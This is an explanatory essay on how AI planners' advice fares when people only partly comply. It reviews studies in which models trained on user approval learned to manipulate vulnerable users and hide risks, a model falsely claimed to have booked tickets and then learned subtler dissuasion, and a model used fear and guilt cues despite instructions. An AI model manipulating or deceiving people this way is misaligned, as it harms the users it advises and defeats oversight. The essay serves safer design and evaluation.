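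Persuasion is much weaker when the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever an opportunity arose. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Views on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the stealth group and 21 points after the open conversation. The chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40% of the stealth group.

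That is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into other topics, but much less so about advisers, because people who consult an evacuation planner are already asking about evacuation.

Chatbots can also persuade people to act against their own interests. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which would leave them with more money whatever the market did. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by 29.3 points.

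People may also reject a planner's advice because another AI argues against it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario with 407 participants. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even if the assistant doesn't tailor its arguments to them. The participants had no prior knowledge of the subject, which is also true of many households facing their first hurricane.

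### Training on approval

An AI system can learn to manipulate people without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. In one test, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and some of them gave higher ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users rated it this way, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another test, users who took a harmful action enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

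The study used simulated users and models that are small by today's standards, so it shows what such training can produce rather than how often it does. But a planner rewarded for compliance would have a similar incentive, and the manipulation could be hard to see in average figures. If it manipulated 2% of households into leaving, overall compliance would rise by at most two points. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of missing every manipulative one.

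### Taking the incentive away

The simplest remedy is to treat compliance as a fixed number when choosing advice, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model does, so the planner gains nothing by changing it. This works only if the planner can't affect the number. If the city tries several versions of the planner and keeps whichever gets the most people out, it will tend to select the one that applies the most pressure. Treating compliance as fixed also removes any reason to send buses or explain the forecast, which repeats Professor Procrastinate's excuse.

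Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs may be an example. An ordinary objective gives an AI system credit for everything its actions lead to, including results it achieves by changing people's beliefs, whereas a path-specific objective gives credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

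To calculate it, the designer estimates how beliefs would develop after some default action, and scores every action as if they had developed that way. Let m be the planner's message, m₀ a plain default message, and B(m) what people believe after receiving m. If the outcome is V(m, B(m)), the planner instead maximises

V(m, B(m₀)).

Doubling the surge forecast no longer improves the planner's score, because it changes only what people believe. The planner can still improve its score by choosing a safer route, which helps anyone who follows it.

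Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated system that recommends articles, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the incentive to change beliefs, but the system can still change them as a side effect. The designer also has to estimate what people would have believed after a message they never received, and generally can't learn this from experiments alone when effects unfold over several steps.

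A path-specific objective also ignores the benefit of honest explanation. If explaining the forecast would raise compliance from 60% to 70% by changing people's beliefs, the planner would still score the explanation no higher than the plain message. The city could have people write the explanation and include it in every message, while the planner chooses only the routes and departure times.

Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice, and a designer can include too much. For example, a local shelter can be a better recommendation than a distant city because more households would accept it, but a planner that had to assume the same acceptance rate for both would miss this. The designer should therefore hold beliefs about the storm fixed but let the planner account for how much effort each recommendation demands.

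### Limiting the means and disclosing them

The city could also give the planner a list of permitted means. It might allow explanations, buses and payments at published rates, but forbid the planner to adjust how frightening a message is. This preserves the benefit of honest explanation, but it is hard to enforce. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a set of experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one version, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Even so, 8.8% of its replies about public policy contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. The figure was 30.3% when they told it to use such cues. (Some of these cues may be harmless, since a truthful flood warning can also frighten people.)

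Banning manipulation may not make an AI much less persuasive. In the policy conversations, the version of the model told to manipulate and the version without those instructions had similar effects on people's beliefs. On health, however, the version told to manipulate was better at getting people to switch sides. A city that forbids manipulation should expect to lose some compliance in cases like the health one.

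Blocking bad messages can also teach a system to use subtler ones. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

Disclosure gives up the least, but seems to offer little protection by itself. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was just as influential when participants knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. They also cite research by Salvi and colleagues in which telling people that a product was sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's ability to promote it.

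Warnings during a conversation may work better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that people followed a chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without warnings, and 53.7% with one type of warning that appeared as they chatted. But none of the warnings made people better at flagging manipulation, so people may have become warier of advice in general. If that type of warning had the same effect on a sound evacuation order, 18 fewer households in every hundred would follow it.

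Explanations may not raise compliance either. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices with 400 people, found that adding a rationale made no detectable difference to how closely they followed an AI's recommendation. Explanations are still worth giving because they help people notice when the advice doesn't fit their circumstances.

### What a refusal can mean

Suppose 10% of the households under an evacuation order live on higher ground than the city's map shows. If 80% of these households and 20% of the others refuse to leave, about 31% of the refusers are safe where they are. Most refusers are still in danger, so the planner shouldn't give up on them, but it has good reason to ask why they are staying. If it had pressured everyone into leaving, it might never have found the error in the map.

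Some refusals don't need fixing. In the winter of 2020–21, English health officials offered daily covid tests to 1,760 people who had been in contact with a case, and 878 declined. Martin, Denford and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement with daily testing instead of self-isolating in contacts of confirmed cases*, report that 343 of them declined because they already had access to tests. Only 12 of those who declined gave usable answers to a later survey, so it is weak evidence of what the others thought. A planner that wants to learn from refusals should ask for a reason at the time and make clear that there is no penalty for answering.

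People may also have a right to refuse even when the planner is correct. In medicine, a competent adult can generally turn down treatment that doctors are sure would help. An elderly man who would rather risk a flood at home than spend his last months in a shelter isn't necessarily making a mistake, because he may value things that the planner's objective leaves out. His right to refuse means little if the planner keeps trying new arguments until he gives in. Once he has understood the risk and decided, the planner should stop trying to persuade him, but still tell him if the forecast changes.

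Pressure can also backfire by provoking reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom, in people who would otherwise have complied. The danger is greatest when most people already intend to comply. Suppose 90% of households plan to follow advice to leave. A threatening message persuades half of the rest, but one in ten of those who had planned to leave now stay in defiance. The message adds 5 percentage points to compliance and removes 9. If only 40% had planned to leave, the same reactions would have added 30 points and removed 4.

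### When refusal harms other people

The right to refuse is weaker when refusing can harm other people. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that using power over someone against their will is justified only to prevent harm to others. A person with an infectious disease who refuses to isolate may harm people who never agreed to the risk. A household that refuses to leave a flood zone may put rescuers' lives at risk.

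Mandates can also reassure people who, like the floodgate owners, would comply if they knew others would. They stop a few people from benefiting from protection that everyone else contributes to. A law is also more open than manipulation, because people can read it, challenge it in court and vote out the politicians who passed it. Reported isolation in England fell around the time it stopped being a legal duty, so mandates may work.

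But the incentive to raise compliance gives a planner a reason to recommend mandates too often. The decision should therefore rest with people who answer to the public, and they should get evidence from someone other than the planner. Mandates also fall on people who can't comply, such as a carer with nobody to take over, and on people who pose no risk. *Daily use of lateral flow devices by contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases* (Love, Ready and colleagues, 2022) describes a large trial in England, run when contacts of covid cases had a legal duty to isolate. About half of the participants were assigned to isolate, and only 10.1% of that group tested positive, so most of the people who isolated were probably not infected. A mandate is easiest to justify when refusal would seriously harm others and no milder measure would work nearly as well.

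### Offering a second option

Martin and colleagues' study offered contacts of covid cases a milder measure, in which they could take a rapid test at home each day and go out for the next 24 hours if it was negative. Half accepted, or 62% excluding those who declined because they already had access to tests.

Offering people a second option can also help with earlier steps of a plan. Among 524 people who answered Martin and colleagues' survey, 52% said they would be more likely to name their contacts if those contacts could test instead of isolating, and 2% said they would be less likely. The main worry was that a negative test would falsely reassure people. After testing negative, 13% reported more risky contact than before the tracing service reached them, but 58% reported less. These were volunteers describing their own behaviour during a winter of tight restrictions, and people might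 have taken more risks at another time.

Between April and July 2021, Love and colleagues enrolled 54,923 contacts in a trial and randomly assigned them to ten days of isolation or a week of daily tests. They wanted to check that testing did not raise transmission by more than 1.9 percentage points compared with isolation. Among close contacts of infected participants, 6.3% became cases themselves in the testing group and 7.5% in the isolation group, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.3).

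People may have complied better with the easier rule, but the trial doesn't establish that this explains the result. All the participants had agreed to take part, so the trial probably missed many people who would have refused both policies. It also assigned each participant a policy instead of letting them choose.

Offering a choice can do harm if it draws people away from a much better first option. The trial makes this less of a concern for testing, and offering both the distant city and the local shelter also works well. Suppose 40% of households would accept the city (worth 10), and 80%, including all of that 40%, would accept the shelter (worth 7). Recommending only the shelter gives an average result of 5.6. If the planner offers both and the 40% still go to the city, another 40% can go to the shelter, and the average rises to 6.8. Even if everyone bound for the city switched to the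 shelter, the average would still be 5.6.

The planner should tell every household from the start that it can drive to the city or go to the shelter. If it mentioned the shelter only to households that had refused to drive, others would learn to refuse in order to hear the second offer. For households that decline both, the city can still suggest moving upstairs and ask for a phone number, so that rescuers know where to look.

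## Testing a plan against partial compliance

A city that explains its advice, pays people to follow it or offers a second option may still not know how many will comply, but it can find out beforehand how much the number matters. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet urge developers to check how a plan performs at different levels of compliance before deploying it, which they call an "adherence-robustness analysis". A plan for a crowd also needs checks on who complies, as the floodgates example showed.

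Suppose an AI planner advises 100 households in the coastal city, ten on each of ten streets, to build sandbag walls before a storm. Without the advice, nobody would build. Each street's wall has ten sections, one per household, and each section costs its household $1,000 in sand and time. A wall holds if at least eight sections are in place, because the street's pumps can handle the water from two gaps. With fewer, it does nothing. On the five lowest streets, a wall that holds saves every household $5,000 in flood damage, including those that didn't help build it. On the five higher streets, it saves each household $1,000.

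### Drawing the compliance curve

The tester starts by assuming that every household complies with the same probability θ, independently of the others. A street's wall then holds with probability

P(θ) = 45θ⁸(1 − θ)² + 10θ⁹(1 − θ) + θ¹⁰.

If all ten walls hold, they prevent $300,000 of damage, so the plan's average value in thousands of dollars is 300P(θ) − 100θ.

| Compliance | Average value of the plan |
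|---|---|
| 20% | −$20,000 |
| 40% | −$36,000 |
| 60% | −$10,000 |
| 70% | +$45,000 |
| 80% | +$123,000 |
| 100% | +$200,000 |

The tester should report four numbers from this curve: the value at full compliance ($200,000), the break-even compliance rate (about 62%), the largest loss (about $37,000, at 43% compliance), and the value at the compliance rate the city expects. If the city expects 70% of households to comply, that last value is $45,000, less than a quarter of what a test that assumed full compliance would give.

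The expected level is an estimate, so if the evidence supports anything from 60% to 80%, the fourth number should be a range, from a loss of $10,000 to a gain of $123,000. When a plan's curve crosses zero more than once, the tester should report every crossing.

### Changing who complies

Next, the tester holds compliance at 70% and changes the pattern.

| Pattern at 70% compliance | Value of the plan |
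|---|---|
| Households comply at random | +$45,000 |
| Seven whole streets comply and three ignore the plan | +$140,000 on average |
| Everyone on the higher streets complies, and 40% on the low streets | −$17,000 |
| Everyone does half the work, then 60 households stop | −$66,000 |

Clustering by place helps this plan because whole streets finish their walls. It would hurt a plan that needed something from every street, such as clearing a shared drain. Selective compliance does harm because the streets that fail to finish are the low ones, which have the most to lose. This could easily happen if people on those streets were older or couldn't afford the sand. In the last row, 70% of the work gets done, but hardly any street has eight complete sections. A rumour that the storm has turned away could cause a mass withdrawal like this.

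The table leaves out strategic compliance because the compliance level then depends on the households' own choices. A household on a higher street pays $1,000 to save at most $1,000, so it gains nothing by building. On a low street, building is worthwhile only if the household's section is likely enough to be the one that makes the wall hold. If everyone expects their neighbours to do nothing, nobody builds and the plan is worth zero. If exactly eight households on a low street build, none of them gains by stopping and the other two have no reason to start. If that happens on all five low streets, the plan is worth $210,000 with only 40% compliance.

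That is more than full compliance achieves, so the test also shows some waste in the plan. The walls on the higher streets save little more than they cost, and the last two sections of each wall are useful only if some households drop out.

### Searching for the worst pattern

The worst result at 70% compliance occurs when exactly seven households on every street build. They spend $70,000 and protect nobody. The best pattern at the same compliance rate is worth $210,000.

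A single cause could produce exactly seven on every street. For example, the city might deliver only enough sand for seven sections to each street. So a tester shouldn't dismiss the pattern, even though its chance would be only about two in a million if households complied independently.

Finding the worst pattern can be hard, because the 100 households could comply in about 10³⁰ different combinations. Here the tester doesn't need to check them all, because only the number of builders on each street matters and the streets don't affect each other. For more complicated plans, a common method is to start with one pattern, change one person's behaviour at a time, and keep any change that makes the result worse.

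This search can miss the worst case, depending on where it starts. If it starts from full compliance, removing any one household saves $1,000 and the wall still holds, so the search stops at once without finding a problem. If it starts from zero compliance, each new builder adds $1,000 to the loss until there are seven on every street, which is the worst case. A tester should therefore start from several patterns of compliance and also try removing whole groups at a time.

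Conditional commitments, which helped the floodgate owners, also help here. If a street starts building only once at least eight households have signed up, and everyone who signs up does their part, the plan never loses money. With 70% of households signing up at random, the plan's average value rises from $45,000 to about $82,000. The rule doesn't help if households start and then stop, so the tester has to run that pattern again.

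### Testing on real people

These calculations depend on assumptions about how people behave, and a field trial can check some of those assumptions. Suppose a city randomly chooses which people to advise. Of those it advises, 40% comply and gain 5 each, and the rest gain nothing. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone the city advised, including those who didn't comply, with everyone it didn't advise. It gives an average gain of 2, less any harm to others. A per-protocol analysis counts only the people who complied, so at best it gives 5.

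Someone who is sure she will follow the advice may care more about the per-protocol figure of 5, but the city should plan around the intention-to-treat figure of 2. The per-protocol figure is also less reliable, because people who follow advice may have been better off to begin with, as in the earlier example of the harmful pill. The intention-to-treat figure applies only to the compliance level in the trial. If staff phoned participants every week to remind them, compliance will probably be lower when the city sends the same advice without the calls.

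A trial should also record whether people reject bad advice more often than good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people who first disagreed with the AI then accepted its answer, separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose people disagree with a planner in 100 cases, and it is right in 80 of them. If they switch to its answer in 48 of those 80 cases and in 12 of the other 20, they accept 60% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, so they are no better than chance at telling which advice to reject.

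Harm to others is harder to measure. Suppose people who comply slow traffic for everyone in their community, and this harm grows with the square of the number who comply. If half the community receives advice, the harm is 1 per person.

| Share advised | Average for people advised | Average for people not advised | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | +1.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
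| 50% | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| All | −2 | – | −2 |

In both rows with a mixture, advised people do better than their neighbours by 2. A trial that compared neighbours would therefore show a gain of 2, even though advising half the community does no good overall and advising everyone does harm.

As in the town with two roads, the city has to compare whole communities. In a saturation design, it randomly decides what share of each community to advise, then randomly chooses the people within each one. It can then measure the harm to people who received no advice in partly advised communities by comparing them with people in communities where nobody was advised. Comparing communities with different shares shows how that harm grows as more people are advised. The communities also have to be far enough apart that traffic from one doesn't affect another.

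Randomising communities takes many more people than randomising individuals, because neighbours tend to behave alike. A trial in rural Ghana randomised villages to test ways of promoting covid vaccination. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) puts the correlation between people in the same village at 0.65. The paper used results from 1,350 people in 137 villages as a benchmark. With that correlation, they give about as much information on average uptake as 200 unrelated people would. The correlation is also a good reason to include clustering by place among the stress patterns.

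Trials can show how people respond to ordinary messages, whether they sign up, and how much their actions affect their neighbours. They are much less useful for finding rare failures. If people abandon a plan midway in one storm out of a hundred, a trial covering ten storms has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Other tests would be too dangerous, such as starting a false rumour during an evacuation to see how many people turn back. A drill can show whether households know where to find the bus, but people may behave very differently when they think the water is really coming.

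### Simulated people

Testers can use simulation for whatever they can't try in the field. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows rules, such as leaving once a certain number of neighbours have left. The tester can simulate thousands of storms and see exactly what the model assumes, but the results can depend heavily on small details of the rules.

An example the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978 can easily be adapted to an evacuation. Suppose one household leaves immediately, a second leaves once one other has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to the hundredth. All 100 households leave. If the second household instead waits for two others to go, only the first one leaves. The two populations would look almost identical in a survey.

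A tester can also build a simulated population by giving a language model a description of each person and asking what that person would do. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an emergency-preparedness simulation of a stadium crowd, in which a language model generated the decisions and messages of up to 13,000 people. The tester can show these simulated people an actual evacuation order, and so doesn't have to invent a rule for how they respond to its wording.

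In the evidence so far, simulated people often sound realistic but don't respond as real people do. Batistoni and colleagues compared simulated people with the real participants in the Ghana trial and a similar one in Sweden, where researchers had checked vaccination against official records. Without data from the trial itself, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants used for the comparison. Four models trained on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

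Training the models on a pilot sample of one-fifth of the trial's participants made their predicted vaccination rates look much more accurate. But their estimates of the effects of the payments and messages mostly reproduced the pilot's random errors, and were not detectably better than assuming no effect. In Sweden, an ordinary regression on four survey questions predicted who would get vaccinated about as well as the language models did.

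Li and Ji (2026) found a similar gap in a much larger comparison, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, which simulated 59,508 participants in climate experiments across 62 countries. The simulated answers were about as accurate as a regression's predictions, but the errors in the estimated effects were twice as large. The models also linked beliefs to actions too tightly. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's simulation. A planner that tested an evacuation order on simulated people like these would probably miss much of the gap between what people intend and what they do.

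Both studies used older or smaller models, so the newest models may do better. Simulation errors also don't all go in the same direction. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) simulated daily life in Philadelphia during a heatwave in July 2024. Even with realistic daily routines, the simulated people changed their activities less than half as much as real households did in a survey. A developer therefore can't correct simulated results with a standard discount.

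### People who never walk away

Refusal is particularly hard to simulate. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, took a sample from 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each sampled conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The simulated messages were very close to the real ones for customers who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price.

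Telling the model it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error, but mostly by making eventual buyers too reluctant. The overall level of resistance looked more accurate, but the wrong people were resisting. In the sandbag plan, that kind of mistake could make a loss look like a gain.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found something similar in games where people choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. One model reproduced the general course of cooperation in the group, but not the variety of individual strategies or how people's choices depended on what others did. That makes simulated people a poor test of strategic compliance, where people decide whether to follow advice based on what others do.

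Testing an AI planner on people simulated by a similar AI can also hide the planner's errors, because both may rely on the same false information. Suppose a household is told to evacuate because the planner's map wrongly shows their street as low-lying. A real household would look out of the window and stay at home, but a simulated one using the same map would leave, and the test would record a success.

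*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) offers some evidence of this. It compared real users' replies to chatbots with simulated ones. When a chatbot challenged something the user had said, a recent GPT model playing the user objected to 21% of the challenges that another GPT model judged correct and 49% of those it judged wrong. Real users objected to 19% and 24%. A tester relying on the simulated users would therefore expect people to object to about twice as many wrong challenges as they really do. If a challenge rested on a mistake that both GPT models shared, it would be judged correct, and the simulated users would rarely object to it.

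Two Claude models did better in one respect. They objected more after a challenge than after agreement, by a margin close to that of real users, but they objected far too often in both cases. Using a different company's model to play the people is therefore a sensible precaution, but the tester still has to check it against human data.

Simulated people can still be useful for deciding what to test on real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses using them to rank interventions rather than to measure the interventions' effects. It suggests reporting simulated and human results together so that others can learn how reliable the rankings are. A developer with 50 versions of an evacuation message could try all of them on simulated households and take the best five to a field trial. The developer should also include a few that did badly, to check whether the simulation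 is ruling out good messages.

### Financial advice that everyone follows

Many current tests cover only the case where people follow the advice fully. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated lives from age 22 to 89 in which people put such requests to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash every year and did what the model recommended. The advice was better than the researchers had expected. It led almost everyone over 30 to hold a sizeable savings buffer and more than 99% of people to invest in the stock market. It was weaker after a job loss, when the models told people to cut spending too sharply even if they had savings.

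Choukhmane and colleagues examine only the quality of this advice and treat people's response to it as a separate question. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that very little is known about whether people act on the advice they hear.

The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* suggests that people may adopt only part of a recommendation. South Korean employees divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to people's final choices. Most people revised their portfolio, and those who did typically made about half of the suggested change. Classing everyone as either following or ignoring the advice would have hidden these partial changes.

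Following half of a financial plan isn't necessarily half as good as following all of it. Suppose an adviser tells someone to keep $10,000 in cash and put the rest of her savings into shares. She buys the shares but never sets aside the cash. If the market falls 40% and she then loses her job and needs $6,000, she has to sell shares that were worth $10,000 before the fall.

Choukhmane and colleagues' method could be extended to cover partial compliance. The simulated people could follow the advice in only some years, or follow the investment advice but not the savings advice, and otherwise behave as similar people in the survey do now. That would produce a compliance curve for financial advice, with full compliance as one point on it.

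### Medical advice in people's hands

The best example of a real test of what happens between an AI's answer and a person's decision is an Oxford-led randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios written with doctors. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

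| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing the right care, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Non-compliance explains only part of the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. People included a relevant condition in their answers only about half as often as the models mentioned one. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them relevant, and people were hardly better than the models at picking the right ones. To improve these results, a developer would need to work on both the questions the model asks and how it presents its conclusions.

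The study used models from 2024, and its participants weren't ill. But it also tested whether evaluations without human participants would have predicted the problem. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient did. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success in each scenario had no detectable relationship with the real participants' success.

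Other users can do much better. In a trial with 68 medical students, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model's help and 32.4% without it. The students probably knew which details mattered and could recognise a good suggestion, so a developer can't use a test with medical students to predict how well the same system will work for the public.

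Much of the other research on patients doesn't observe what they do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, notes that studies of whether people would use chatbots for self-diagnosis and follow their advice relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

### The missing benchmark

No public benchmark appears to vary how much of an AI's plan people carry out. Widely used tests of AI agents include simulated users, but these tend to make the task easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators so cooperative that AI agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. Chen adds that the simulated user in τ-bench, the test used in that comparison, has a fixed goal and can't abandon it.

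The nearest thing to such a benchmark is probably *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), which simulates users who are uncooperative in conversation. But these users still provide everything the agent needs to complete the task, so the test measures whether an agent can cope with a difficult customer, not what happens if the customer does only half of the plan.

A useful benchmark could start with simple problems like the sandbag plan. Each problem would specify the baseline and the effect of every combination of actions. The AI would recommend a plan, and the benchmark would score that plan at several levels and patterns of compliance, including some patterns the AI hadn't seen. It would need to deduct points for failing to improve on the baseline, because otherwise an AI could avoid every loss by recommending that people do nothing.

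Researchers can start by reporting results both as people used the advice and as if they had always followed it. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for people sorting emails into genuine and fraudulent. When a system chose which emails to show advice on, people were right 82% of the time. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the advice shown. People also followed 85% of the advice they hadn't asked for, compared with 96% when they could choose to request it. A test should therefore deliver advice the same way the finished product will.

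The 85% is easy to calculate because each decision affects only one email. For an evacuation, the developer would need a traffic model to work out what would have happened if everyone had complied.

### What a developer should publish

Under CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, two reporting standards for clinical trials of AI, researchers should report whether people were involved in handling the AI's input data and what expertise users needed. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that the standards don't specifically require researchers to categorise how people and the AI interact.

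Before a plan is used at scale, its developer should publish:

- the baseline, the outcome it measured and the evidence for both
- the compliance curve, its four main numbers and the pattern of compliance it assumes
- the expected range of compliance, and whether that comes from observed behaviour or from what people said
- the result under each stress pattern, and the worst pattern found, with the method of searching for it
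- the intention-to-treat result of any trial, the share of each community that received advice, and the effect on people who didn't
- which model played any simulated people, whether the planner comes from the same family, and how well the simulation matched a human experiment
- which failures nobody has tested, and why
- how the developer will measure compliance once the plan is in use, and what result would make it change or withdraw the plan.

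Publishing some of these details could do harm. A description of the worst pattern might help a saboteur, and a high compliance forecast might persuade some people that they needn't comply. The developer can give those details to an independent evaluator and publish only a summary. The evaluator should also choose some of the stress patterns, because a developer that picks all of its own tests can avoid the ones its plan would fail.

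The rule for withdrawing a plan should be specific enough to apply in a hurry. For the sandbag plan, the city could announce that a street will build a wall only if at least eight households have signed up by noon on the day before the storm. It could tell residents of all other streets to move their belongings upstairs instead.
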